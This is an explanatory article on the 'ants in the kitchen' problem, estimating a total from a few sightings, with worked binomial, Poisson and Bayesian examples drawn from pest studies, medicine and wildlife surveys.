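# The "ants in the kitchen" problem: estimating a total from the few cases seen

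## What is the ants in the kitchen problem?

The ants in the kitchen problem is how to estimate the total number of something from the few that somebody has seen. In the standard example, a person sees three ants on a kitchen counter and wants to know how many ants there are. A doctor with three reports of a drug's side effect has the same problem, and so does a building inspector who has found three cracked welds.

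One quick answer is that there are three ants, which assumes that no ant escapes notice. Another uses the folk rule that there are a hundred ants for every one you see, which gives 300 and assumes that ninety-nine in every hundred escape notice. Nobody has checked either assumption. Both answers are naive readings, meaning that they treat the count as the total or multiply it by a fixed factor that nobody has measured.

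### The saying and its relatives

The version about ants is an everyday saying with no established author. Similar sayings about cockroaches are better documented. Baker (2003), in *Cockroach Theory (1990)*, posted to a mailing list about American English, quoted a Dallas Morning News item from August 1985. In it, a writer named Sanders described a "Rat/Roach Theory", according to which anyone who turns on the kitchen light late at night and sees one cockroach or mouse assumes that 10 or 12 more are running around. Sanders called this "the automatic assumption", so the idea was probably already old.

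Investors took it up soon afterwards. *“There is never one cockroach” (business adage)* traces one version to Warren Buffett's 1989 annual report for the holding company Berkshire Hathaway: "never is there just one cockroach in the kitchen." In October 2025, after two companies in the car business went bankrupt, Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that "when you see one cockroach, there are probably more", as Bloomberg reported in *Dimon’s ‘Cockroach’ Fear Revives Threat of Cracks in Credit* (2025).

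People who repeat the saying rarely attach a measured number to it. Melissa Brown, an analyst at Prudential-Bache Securities, gave one when USA Today interviewed her in January 1990; *Cockroach Theory (1990)* (Bapopik, 2003) reproduces the article. She said that a company with one disappointing quarter had a 35 to 40 percent chance of disappointing again in the next, which means that most such companies did not.

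The general idea has no settled technical name either. When someone asked for one in a Straight Dope message board thread called *What principle is this?*, the replies included Bayesian reasoning (revising a belief based on evidence), extrapolation, the principle of mediocrity and "Where there's smoke, there's fire".

### Total, count and detection probability

Stating the problem properly takes three quantities. The total, N, is the number of ants that exist, seen or not. The count, n, is the number that somebody saw, which here is three. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the person sees and counts a given ant during the search. One relation connects them:

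expected count = N × p

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same search in the same kitchen. Each ant adds one to the count with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds p, and N ants add N × p. The averages add up even when ants follow one another along a trail and so tend to appear together. If some ants are easier to see than others, p is their average probability of being seen. Wildlife biologists use the same relation for birds heard from a fixed spot, kangaroos spotted from an aeroplane and tigers photographed by automatic cameras.

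Dividing the count by p gives a rough estimate of the total, so the multiplier is 1/p. If p = 1, the multiplier is 1 and three visible ants mean a total of three. If p = 0.01, the multiplier is 100 and three visible ants suggest a total of 300. Each naive reading therefore amounts to an unstated guess about p.

It is easy to think of p as a fact about ants. It is a fact about a particular search for ants. A person who glances at the counter for two seconds has a lower p than one who spends an hour on the floor with a torch, and the difference between them is search effort, meaning how much looking produced the count. (The relation also takes for granted that all three specks are ants. A coffee ground that someone counts as an ant is a false positive.)

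### How an ant escapes the count

An ant has to pass through six stages before it is counted. It must be out of the nest, in the kitchen rather than the garden or the next room, and in view rather than behind the toaster. A person must then notice it, remember it, and report it to whoever is adding up the total. Some ants drop out at each stage. The table follows 300 ants through the six stages, with chances invented for illustration.

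| Stage | Chance of passing, for an ant that has got this far | Ants left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the nest | 0.10 | 30 |
| In the kitchen | 0.50 | 15 |
| In view | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| Noticed | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| Remembered | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| Reported | 0.90 | 3.0 |

The detection probability p is the product of the middle column: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90, or just over 0.01. The chances can be multiplied because each applies only to the ants that passed every earlier stage. The folk factor of a hundred happens to be right in this invented kitchen. But if only 2 percent of the ants are out of the nest instead of 10 percent, p falls to 0.002, and the estimated total from the same three ants on the counter rises to nearly 1,500.

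Figures for these stages are patchy, and some vary widely. Only a small share of a colony's ants are outside the nest at any moment, according to University of Minnesota Extension. Foragers, the workers that leave the nest to find food, make up 5 to 10 percent of the colony in most pest species, according to *ant foragers are essential workers*, an article in the trade magazine Pest Management Professional. But researchers who marked workers and dug up whole nests of the Florida harvester ant, which is not a kitchen pest, found that foragers averaged 41 percent of the colony (*Vertical organization of the division of labor within nests*). The multiplier differs eightfold between 5 and 41 percent, even before accounting for how many ants reach the house. Foragers also spend part of their time inside the nest, so the share of the colony outside at any moment is smaller than the share that forages.

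Even very thorough searchers miss cases at the "in view" stage. Scientific American's *The Walls Have Compound Eyes* describes a team of entomologists who searched 50 houses around Raleigh, North Carolina, with headlamps, kneepads and suction tubes. They collected more than 10,000 specimens and 579 species, but still considered the species total a significant undercount, partly because they had not looked behind walls, in drawers or under heavy furniture. The time of day also affects how many cases are in view. *Mark-and-Recapture Methods for Studying Domestic Cockroach Populations* (Bulow and Huggins, 1968) reports a study in an Iowa State University building where cockroach traps were checked several times a day for 16 days. Over 93 percent of the catch came during the dark hours, so someone inspecting the building at noon would have underestimated the infestation.

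The best evidence on the stages that depend on people comes from New Jersey. Wang, Bischoff and colleagues (2018), in *Residents Attitudes and Home Sanitation Predict Presence of German Cockroaches*, interviewed residents of 388 apartments and left four sticky traps in each for two weeks. Of the residents whose traps caught cockroaches, 36 percent had said they were unaware of any. The share was 52 percent where the traps caught five or fewer, 23 percent where they caught six to ten, and 4 percent where they caught more than ten. Residents who said they were unaware may never have noticed a cockroach, may have forgotten it, or may have preferred not to mention it to a stranger, so these percentages combine the last three stages.

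The fall from 52 to 4 percent could happen even if each cockroach is no easier to notice in a bad infestation. Suppose a resident has a 10 percent chance of noticing each cockroach, independently of the others. The chance of missing all of them is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of cockroaches, which is 59 percent for five cockroaches and 4 percent for thirty. A household can therefore be good at knowing whether it has cockroaches but have almost no idea how many.

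Wang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no studies had related the size of a household cockroach population to how often residents see one. The nearest thing is a ratio for traps. Richard S. Patterson's laboratory at the US Department of Agriculture repeatedly released thousands of cockroaches into test kitchens and set traps. For each cockroach caught in 24 hours, about 800 more were living in the kitchen, according to The Washington Post's *To Count Hidden Cockroach*. The article applies this ratio to sightings, replacing the old rule of ten unseen cockroaches for every one seen with the claim that there can be 1,000. That goes further than the trap results support, because a baited trap left in the dark all night may not catch the same number of cockroaches as a person would see on a brief visit to the kitchen, and the article gives no way to convert one count into the other.

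Using 75 traps and some catching by hand, Bulow and Huggins marked 541 brown-banded cockroaches in 16 days, out of a population they estimated at 1,617. That is one in three, compared with Patterson's one in 800. The species and buildings differ, but much of the gap must come from their more intensive search, so a multiplier from one search may not apply to another.

### How chance moves a small count

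Suppose the householder somehow knew that N was 300 and p was 0.01. The expected count would be three, but a single look could still turn up one ant or six. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count when N separate ants each have the same chance p of ending up in it:

P(n) = [N! / (n! (N − n)!)] × pⁿ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which n ants the person sees. The rest is the probability that the person sees those ants and misses the others. For 300 ants and p = 0.01, the chance of seeing exactly three is only about 22 percent.

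When N is large and p is small, a simpler formula gives almost the same answers. This is the Poisson distribution, which needs only the expected count, λ = N × p:

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

Here e is the constant 2.718…. With λ = 3, the person sees no ants in about 5 percent of looks, seven or more in about 3 percent, and one to six in the rest. The number of ants in the house is 300 throughout. Both formulas assume that the person sees or misses each ant independently of the others. Ants on a trail break that assumption because they show clumping, a tendency to occur in groups, so their counts vary more than either formula predicts.

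In this problem, "rare" describes the sightings. Even with 10,000 ants in the wall, a person who sees only three has a rare-event problem. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures its typical chance variation, is the square root of the expected count. That is about 17, or 6 percent, for an expected count of 300, and about 1.7, or 58 percent, for an expected count of three. So a householder who sees three ants on Monday and five on Tuesday has learned almost nothing about whether the ants are multiplying.

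Two rooms in the Iowa building show how this affects an estimate. Bulow and Huggins trapped cockroaches, marked them with a dot of paint, released them, and estimated each room's population from the number of marked ones they recaptured. In the room where they kept live pheasants, they made 37 recaptures and estimated 988 brown-banded cockroaches, with 95 percent confidence limits (a range calculated to contain the true total 95 times in 100) of 767 to 1,388. In the room for the study of lakes, they made five recaptures and estimated 117, with limits of 50 to 366. The upper limit is almost twice the lower one for the pheasant room, but about seven times the lower one for the other room, because that estimate is based on only five recaptures.

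### From the count back to the total

In practice, the householder knows the count but not the total, which is the reverse of the case above. The same formulas still apply, with the count fixed at three, p fixed at 0.01, and the total varied. The probability of counting exactly three ants is about 0.06 if there are 100 in the house, about 0.22 if there are 300, and about 0.09 if there are 600. A count of three is therefore nearly four times as probable with 300 ants as with 100. The probability of the actual count under a supposed total is called the likelihood of that total.

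Likelihood measures how well a total accounts for the count and leaves out how plausible the total was to begin with, so the higher likelihood of 300 does not make it nearly four times as probable as 100. The prior is the probability a person gives each possible total before looking, and the posterior is the probability after taking the sightings into account. Multiplying each total's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior.

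Suppose the householder has lived in the building for years and, for simplicity, considers only two totals: 100 ants, with a prior of 80 percent, and 300 ants, with a prior of 20 percent. Three ants appear. Multiplying each prior by the probability of seeing three ants under that total gives 0.80 × 0.061 = 0.049 and 0.20 × 0.225 = 0.045, which rescale to posteriors of 52 and 48 percent. The sighting more than doubles the probability of 300 ants, but 100 ants remains slightly more likely. A neighbour who started with even odds and saw the same three ants would calculate, also correctly, a 79 percent probability of 300 ants.

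A prior can come from data. Scientific American reports that the entomologists in the Raleigh survey found ants in all 50 houses and German cockroach infestations in three. Before seeing any insects, a resident of a similar house could be nearly certain that it had ants and would have good reason to doubt that it had German cockroaches.

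## What total does a small count imply when the chance of noticing each case is known?

The householder who weighed 100 ants against 300 ignored every other total. A fuller answer gives each possible number of ants its own probability, and the arithmetic is simplest when the householder knows p. Suppose the kitchen floor has 20 equal tiles, and the householder picks one at random and finds three ants on it. If ants settle on the tiles independently of one another and stay put, each had a 1 in 20 chance of being on the chosen tile, so p = 0.05. (Ants that gather in groups break the first condition, and in most real searches p is itself uncertain.)

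### The simple estimate

Dividing the count by p gives

estimated total = n / p = 3 / 0.05 = 60

Over many searches, this estimate averages to the true total, because the average count is N × p and dividing by p leaves N. A single search can still be far off, so the estimate of 60 needs a range around it. If the kitchen has exactly 60 ants, there is a 15 percent chance that the tile holds just one, which would give an estimate of 20.

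### A probability for every total

The range comes from the same update as before, with all the totals included. The binomial formula gives the likelihood of each total N:

P(3 | N) = [N(N − 1)(N − 2) / 6] × 0.05³ × 0.95ᴺ⁻³

A common prior makes the probability of each total N proportional to 1/N, so 100 ants is half as probable as 50. A total between 10 and 100 is then about as probable as one between 100 and 1,000, which suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude.

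Multiplying the likelihood by 1/N cancels the first N in the square brackets, and rescaling gives the posterior:

P(N | 3) = [(N − 1)(N − 2) / 2] × 0.05³ × 0.95ᴺ⁻³

Statisticians call this a negative binomial distribution. It also describes the number of rolls of a 20-sided die needed to get a third 1. A 1 comes up once every 20 rolls on average, so three take an average of 60 rolls, and the posterior mean is 60 ants. In general, the posterior mean under this prior is n/p, the same as the simple estimate. The standard deviation is √(n(1 − p)) / p, which is about 34 here.

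A 95 percent interval with 2.5 percent of the probability on each side runs from 14 to 142 ants, a tenfold range. It extends further above the mean (82 ants) than below it (46), because the total cannot be less than the three ants already seen but has no upper limit. The most probable totals are 40 and 41, and the median is 54. Knowing p still makes the folk rule's answer of 300 ants very unlikely, since the probability of 300 or more is about 3 in 100,000.

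Another common choice is a flat prior, which makes every total equally probable before the search. Comoglio, Fracchia and Rinaldi (2013) defend it in *Bayesian Inference from Count Data Using Discrete Uniform Priors*, arguing that someone with no reason to prefer one total over another should treat them all alike. They worked out the posterior for the number of objects scattered evenly through a volume, given a count from a known fraction of it. This is the tile problem in three dimensions. In terms of the die, the total is now one less than the number of rolls needed to get a fourth 1, so its mean is 4 × 20 − 1 = 79 ants.

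The table also includes a second kitchen, where the householder finds 30 ants on the tile. The intervals for 30 ants are rounded to the nearest five.

| Ants seen | Prior | Mean total | Standard deviation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/N | 60 | 34 | 14 to 142 |
| 3 | Flat | 79 | 39 | 22 to 172 |
| 30 | 1/N | 600 | 107 | 410 to 825 |
| 30 | Flat | 619 | 109 | 425 to 850 |

With 30 ants and the 1/N prior, the standard deviation falls from 56 percent of the mean to 18 percent, and the top of the interval is only twice the bottom. Switching to a flat prior adds (1 − p)/p to the mean, whatever the count. That is 19 ants in both kitchens, which raises a mean of 60 by nearly a third but a mean of 600 by only 3 percent.

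An exercise in Downey (2020), *Think Bayes, Second Edition*, has another count of three with a known p. To convince a fire marshal that a lecture hall holds no more than 1,200 people, a speaker asks whose birthday falls on each of three dates. Two people raise their hands for the first date, one for the second and nobody for the third. Three dates cover 3/365 of all birthdays, so the simple estimate is 365 people. With a flat prior from 1 to 2,000, Downey gets a posterior mean of 486, which is higher by 121, as (1 − p)/p predicts. Three cases are too few to tell whether the audience is nearer 300 or 600, but the probability that the hall is over its limit is only about 1 percent.

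Microbiologists spread a known fraction of a sample on a plate, count the colonies that grow, and usually discard counts below 30 as unreliable. Comoglio and colleagues instead used such counts to follow a soil bacterium dying off over four weeks. More than half of the later counts were zero, but they estimated a survival curve from the posteriors. They also showed that when someone examines several separate fractions, only the total count and the total fraction matter. A householder who finds three ants on the first tile and none on the next two therefore has three ants from 3/20 of the floor, and the simple estimate drops from 60 to 20.

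### Why small counts leave so much to the prior

A count of three hardly distinguishes between totals that are far apart. The likelihood of 60 ants is only 1.8 times that of 30 and 2.6 times that of 120. The 1/N prior makes 30 ants twice as probable as 60 before the search, so 30 remains slightly more probable afterward. If 30 ants are counted on the tile instead of three, the likelihood of 600 is nearly 500 times that of 300 and about 15,000 times that of 1,200, so a prior that only doubles or halves the odds has little effect.

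The effect can be worse in other counting problems. In one that Downey takes from the statistician Frederick Mosteller, a railway numbers its locomotives from 1 upwards and someone sees number 60. With a flat prior that stops at 500 locomotives, the posterior mean is 207. The mean rises to 333 if the prior stops at 1,000, and to 552 if it stops at 2,000. The upper limit, which is a guess, largely determines the answer. In the ant problem the limit hardly matters as long as it is high enough, because p is known and the likelihood of very large totals therefore shrinks by about 5 percent with each extra ant.

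Because the choice of prior matters, statisticians have looked for a default prior for someone with no information. In 2013 William Link, of the US Geological Survey, recommended that ecologists use 1/N instead of the flat prior. Gopalaswamy and Delampady (2016) wrote that ecologists took up this advice immediately and widely, but warned that the advice relied on mathematical results that do not always apply. Villa and Walker (2014), in *A cautionary note on the discrete uniform prior for the binomial N*, objected that 1/N has no probabilistic meaning and asked why anyone should prefer it to 1/N² or 1/N³. In the ant problem, using 1/N² instead of 1/N would lower the posterior mean from 60 to about 42 for three ants, and from 600 to about 581 for 30 ants.

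Much of that dispute concerns searches with an unknown p, where a flat prior can produce a "posterior" whose probabilities do not add up to one. With a known p, both priors give usable answers, which tend to agree once there is enough data. Villa and Walker compared 1/N with a prior of their own on well-known records of 68 different snowshoe hares caught a total of 145 times over six days. The median population estimates were 81.5 and 81.0.

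For three ants, the disagreement between 42, 60 and 79 is a good reason to distrust all three defaults. A flat prior from 1 to 1,000 assigns a 90 percent probability to more than 100 ants before any are seen. Hardly anyone would expect that many in a kitchen they had been living in. Downey prefers a prior built from background information, arguing that the extra information helps when there is little data and that the choice of prior makes little difference when there is plenty.

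### Using what other kitchens have shown

An informed prior can start with totals from similar places. Suppose a pest controller has cleared 100 kitchens in the same kind of building and counted the ants in each. Say 60 kitchens had 20 ants each, 30 had 60 and 10 had 200. These figures become the prior, which we then update using the three ants seen on the tile.

| Total | Prior | Probability of finding three ants | Posterior |
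|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.060 | 34% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.230 | 65% |
| 200 | 10% | 0.007 | Under 1% |

The posterior mean is 47 ants. The count nearly rules out a total of 200 but does less to distinguish 20 from 60, so the estimate in that range still depends heavily on the records.

Pest controllers visit kitchens that somebody has complained about, so their records may suit a householder who has already seen a trail of ants but overstate the total in an ordinary kitchen. The records must also contain totals, because a list of how many ants other people happened to see would leave the unseen ants still to be estimated. An informed prior should also leave some probability for totals larger than any on record. Otherwise, a householder who found 30 ants on the tile would put nearly all the probability on 200, the largest total in these records, even though a kitchen with 200 ants would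 produce a count of exactly 30 only about once in 16 million searches.

Past infestations in the same kitchen also help, but how much depends on whether the householder thinks the same nest is responsible. A physics example from E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which Downey works through on a computer, shows how much this can matter. A detector has a 10 percent chance of registering each particle that passes through it. It registers 10 particles in the first second and 16 in the next. Two robots estimate how many particles passed through.

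Robot A knows nothing about the source, which for all it knows could be a different one each second. With a flat prior on the strength of the source, it estimates 109 particles for the first one-second interval and 169 for the second. Robot B knows that a single long-lived source sits in a fixed position, so it can use both readings to improve each estimate. Its estimate for the second interval is only 137.5, because the low first reading suggests a weaker source. The higher second reading then leads it to raise its estimate for the first interval from 109 to 131.5. The later particles are evidence about the source of both counts, even though they had no effect on the earlier particles. A householder who is sure that the same nest supplies the ants each evening can likewise use Tuesday's count to correct Monday's estimate.

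### When the count is zero

If the tile is empty, the simple estimate is zero whatever the value of p. A householder who glanced at one tile and one who searched half the floor would both conclude that there are no ants, even though the first has much weaker evidence for it.

The chance of missing them all is more informative. Each ant has a probability of 1 − p of being somewhere else, so a search misses all N ants with probability

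P(0 | N) = (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.05, an empty tile would be unsurprising in a kitchen with 10 ants, where it would happen 60 percent of the time. It would still happen about 5 percent of the time with 58 ants. A common convention treats a total as ruled out if it would produce an empty search less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

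The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For p = 0.05, it gives 60, while the exact answer is 58.4.

Doctors know the same equation as the rule of three. They have the opposite problem, since they know how many patients they have treated but do not know the risk to each one. If the risk of a complication is r, the chance that none of m patients suffers it is (1 − r)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives

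r ≈ 3 / m

So if nothing has gone wrong in 300 operations, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the risk is about 1 in 100. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch examined published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest. By the rule, a limit of 12 in 100 corresponds to only 25 patients, too few to rule out an unacceptably high risk.

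The approximation is slightly too high for small numbers of patients. With 20 patients it gives 15 percent, while the exact limit is 14 percent. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested using 3/(m + 1.7) instead, where m is the number of patients. This stays within about 1 percent of the exact value for three or more patients.

Drug regulators also tell companies, in their guidance, to use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials and was found only after the drug went on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. A reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 300 people, and the rule would then give an upper limit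 of 1 in 100. The limit comes from the size of the trial, so it would be the same for a reaction that never happens.

A Bayesian can include what people knew before the trial, but default priors work especially badly when the count is zero. In the ant problem, the 1/N prior can't allow for an empty kitchen, because 1/0 is infinite. A flat prior that starts at zero gives a posterior mean of 19 ants after one empty tile, with slightly more than 95 percent of the probability on 58 or fewer.

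Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) found the same problem when estimating risks in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their example, borrowed from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent, which doctors inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. Several standard "noninformative" priors give upper limits for the new agent's risk that range from practically zero to 1.8 percent. The highest limit matches the rule of three and is 12 times the old agent's risk.

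Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior based on the old agent. They set its average at the old agent's risk, 0.15 percent, and allowed a 5 percent chance that the new agent was more than five times as dangerous. After the 167 patients without an event, the estimated risk was 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that it was below 0.11 percent.

That drop is suspiciously large. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, doctors would expect an average of only a quarter of a reaction among 167 patients, so seeing none should not have cut the estimate to a seventh. The estimate fell so far because of the shape of the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to their two judgments. That curve also implies roughly a two in three chance that the risk is below one in a million, which is a strong claim about a new drug, and they give no reason for it. Anyone building an informed prior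 for a rare event should check what it implies about very small values as well as its average and upper end.

Their second, stronger example is Casey, Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave a false positive, and nobody had yet seen one. Taking that rate as zero would make it certain that she was ill. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 4,333, which would put her chance of being ill at 1.8 percent. With a prior based on medical experts' advice, the estimated false positive rate was 1 in 14,000 and her chance of being ill was 5.3 percent. The supposedly cautious upper limit therefore put the danger to Casey at about a third of the best estimate.

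### Repeated empty searches

Several empty tiles are stronger evidence of a small total than one. Suppose the householder looks at one random tile every evening, and the ants wander enough between evenings that each look is a fresh chance to see them. The probability of seeing none of N ants on any of k evenings is (1 − p) raised to the power N × k. With p = 0.05, this probability falls below 5 percent after one evening for 60 ants, six evenings for 10 ants and 59 evenings for a single ant, so a large infestation can be ruled out much sooner than the last ant.

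For *Inferring the absence of a species*, Kéry (2002) made 645 visits to 87 sites over five years, looking for three European snake species. A visit turned up at least one asp viper 70 percent of the time at sites with a large population, and 23 percent of the time at sites with a small one. A surveyor who does not know whether a site has any snakes should plan for a small population. On that basis, Kéry calculated that it takes 12 visits in a row without a sighting to assume with 95 percent probability that a site has no asp vipers, 26 for grass snakes and 34 for smooth snakes. Few surveys include that many visits, and Kéry suggested that some species may be more widespread than people think.

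After 12 visits, the chance of having missed a small population of vipers every time falls below 5 percent, since 0.77¹² is about 0.04. This is the probability of finding nothing if the vipers are there, but the surveyor wants the probability that the vipers are there if nothing was found. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, point out that ecologists often confuse the two, a mistake known as the inverse fallacy. Converting the first probability into the second requires a prior probability that the vipers are there.

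Suppose a single visit detects a rare species half the time when it is present. Six visits will all miss it with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If 250 of 1,000 sites have the species, six visits will miss it at about four of them. They will also find nothing at the 750 sites where it is absent. The chance that the species is present at a site after six empty visits is therefore 4 in 754, or about 0.5 percent. If 750 of the sites have the species, the chance is about 12 in 262, or 4.6 percent, which is about nine times as high.

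In symbols, let a be the prior probability that the species is present and d the chance that one visit detects it if so. After k empty visits,

P(present) = a(1 − d)ᵏ / [a(1 − d)ᵏ + 1 − a]

For the asp viper, with d = 0.23, the formula's result depends heavily on how likely the site was to have vipers before the search. If the chance was 50 percent, 12 empty visits reduce it to 4 percent, so Kéry's figure is about right. At a sunny, rocky site where a herpetologist would have put the chance at 90 percent, 12 empty visits still leave a 28 percent chance that vipers are there. Getting below 5 percent would take 20 visits.

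The same formula can tell a surveyor how many visits to plan. If t is the largest remaining chance of presence that the surveyor will accept, the number needed is

k = ln[t(1 − a) / (a(1 − t))] / ln(1 − d)

rounded up to a whole number. Wintle and colleagues consider a species that historical records place at 10 percent of sites, and that each visit has a 30 percent chance of detecting. To be 99 percent sure of its absence takes seven empty visits. A surveyor who ignored the records and started with even odds would need 13, and would spend the extra six visits proving something the records had already made likely.

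They also applied the method to real surveys of the cascade tree frog at 64 sites in eastern Australia. At an occupied site, a night-time search detected the frog 56 percent of the time, and an automatic tape recorder 35 percent. At the best habitat in the study, a large stream with palms, a surveyor would need about nine empty searches or 18 empty nights of recording to be 95 percent sure that there were no frogs. Less promising streams needed fewer, because frogs were less likely to be there before any search was made.

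These numbers all assume that visits are independent. If a frog stays silent through a dry month, four recordings in that month may be little better than one. The householder has the same problem if the nest is behind a sealed skirting board and its ants never cross the floor. For those ants p is zero, so a hundred evenings without a sighting would provide no evidence about them.

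## Does seeing one mean there are more?

The saying about cockroaches claims both that there are more cockroaches than the one in view and that seeing one is a reason to think so. The first claim can be true without the second. If every kitchen in a building has ants, a householder who sees one is right to believe there are others, but would have been just as right to believe the kitchen had ants before seeing any.

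Whether a sighting is evidence of more ants depends on how ants come to be in the kitchen. The three models below all average 20 ants per kitchen, and in all of them the householder sees each ant independently with probability p = 0.05. On average, the householder therefore sees one ant and misses 19. The models differ only in how the total varies around 20.

### Ants that arrive independently

Suppose ants wander in from the garden one at a time, each without regard to the others, and the householder knows from long experience that this kitchen has 20 on average. The total then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. To find the probability of seeing n ants and missing u, multiply the Poisson probability of a total of n + u by the binomial probability of seeing exactly n of them:

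P(n, u) = [e⁻²⁰ × 20ⁿ⁺ᵘ / (n + u)!] × [(n + u)! / (n! u!)] × 0.05ⁿ × 0.95ᵘ

The two (n + u)! terms cancel. Since 20 × 0.05 = 1 and 20 × 0.95 = 19, the rest separates into two parts:

P(n, u) = [e⁻¹ × 1ⁿ / n!] × [e⁻¹⁹ × 19ᵘ / u!]

The first part is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and involves only the seen ants. The second is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 19 and involves only the unseen ones. The numbers of seen and unseen ants are therefore independent, so the householder should expect 19 unseen ants after seeing none, one or three.

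Seeing more ants has two opposite effects on the expected number still unseen. For any given total, each ant seen leaves one fewer to find, but a higher count also makes higher totals more probable. If the total follows a Poisson distribution, these effects cancel exactly, so the number seen doesn't change the expected number unseen.

After seeing three ants, this householder estimates a total of 22, although dividing the count by p gives 60. Someone who knows the average has good reason to attribute the extra ants to luck, because with an average count of one, about 8 percent of searches find three or more ants.

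### Kitchens with none or many

A new tenant does not know the kitchen's own average, μ. There may be a nest behind the wall, in which case ants arrive constantly, or there may be no nest within reach. The tenant knows only that μ varies widely from kitchen to kitchen and averages 20 across all of them.

The gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe this. It covers positive quantities and has two settings, called the shape and the rate, whose ratio is the mean. A shape of 0.1 and a rate of 0.005 give a mean of 20 with extreme variation. About 59 percent of kitchens then have no ants at all, while about 6 percent have a μ above 100. Leaving out constants, the prior probability of each μ is proportional to

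μ⁰·¹⁻¹ × e^(−0.005μ)

The likelihood of counting n ants is proportional to μⁿ × e^(−0.05μ), because the count is Poisson with a mean of 0.05μ. Multiplying the two gives

μⁿ⁺⁰·¹⁻¹ × e^(−0.055μ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a shape of n + 0.1 and a rate of 0.055. For any particular μ, the first model applies and the average number unseen is 0.95μ whatever the count. The count matters here only because it helps the tenant estimate μ:

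average number unseen = 0.95 × (n + 0.1) / 0.055 ≈ 1.7 + 17.3n

The expected number of unseen ants is about 2 after an empty search, 19 after seeing one ant and 54 after seeing three. Each additional ant seen raises the expected number of unseen ants by 17.

The saying is a good guide in these kitchens. The chance that any unseen ants exist is 96 percent after a single sighting, compared with 25 percent after an empty search. The average number of unseen ants is 19 after a single sighting and 2 after an empty search. It was also 19 before the search, and one sighting leaves it unchanged because a search finds one ant on average.

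### A limited number of places

Now suppose the kitchen has 40 crevices, each with room for one ant and each occupied with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The average total is again 20. If the householder sees no ant in a crevice, either an ant is there and escaped notice, with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, or the crevice is empty, with probability 0.5. The chance that it holds an unseen ant is therefore 0.475 / 0.975, or about 0.487. After n sightings there are 40 − n such crevices, so

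average number unseen = 0.487 × (40 − n)

Each ant seen occupies a place where an unseen ant could have been, which lowers the average number of unseen ants by about 0.5. Kitchen ants don't behave like this, but territorial animals might come close.

| Ants seen | Unseen: independent arrivals, known average | Unseen: average varies between kitchens | Unseen: 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1.7 | 19.5 |
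| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 19 | 53.5 | 18.0 |

A single formula covers all three columns. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When the householder sees each ant independently with probability p,

covariance of seen and unseen = p(1 − p) × (variance of the total − mean of the total)

The mean total is 20 in every model, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 20 for independent arrivals, 4,020 for the widely varying kitchens and 10 for the 40 crevices. The covariances between seen and unseen ants are therefore 0, 190 and about −0.5. Seeing more ants implies more unseen ones only when the variance of the total exceeds its mean, which is the mathematical sign of clumping.

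Checking the saying requires figures from many kitchens. Every house in the Raleigh survey had ants, so an owner who saw one would have learned nothing about whether the house had them, whereas an owner who saw a German cockroach would have learned that the house was among the 6 percent with an infestation. Melissa Brown's figure for how often one disappointing quarter follows another needs a similar comparison. To know whether the first bad quarter was a warning, an investor would also need to know how often companies that had not just disappointed go on to have a bad quarter.

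The answer also depends on what the observer knows about the kitchen. The first column of the table applies to a long-standing tenant who knows the kitchen's average, and the second applies to a newcomer. After seeing the same three ants, the tenant can correctly expect 19 more and the newcomer 54 more.

### Following a clump

Ants also clump within a kitchen. If most tiles are empty and the occupied ones are next to each other, an ant on one tile is a good reason to look at the neighbouring tiles. In 1990, Steven Thompson introduced a formal version of this for surveys, called adaptive cluster sampling. *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach* (Meeden and Qureshi, 2024) describes how it works for a rare plant or animal. The surveyor divides the area into squares and searches a random few. If a square contains the species, the surveyor also searches the squares above, below,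 left and right of it, and continues outward until only empty squares surround the occupied patch.

Averaging the counts over every square searched would overestimate the total, because the search moves towards the animals. Thompson's correction replaces the count in each of the original random squares with the average for the patch it belongs to. The surveyor then multiplies the mean of those figures by the number of squares in the area.

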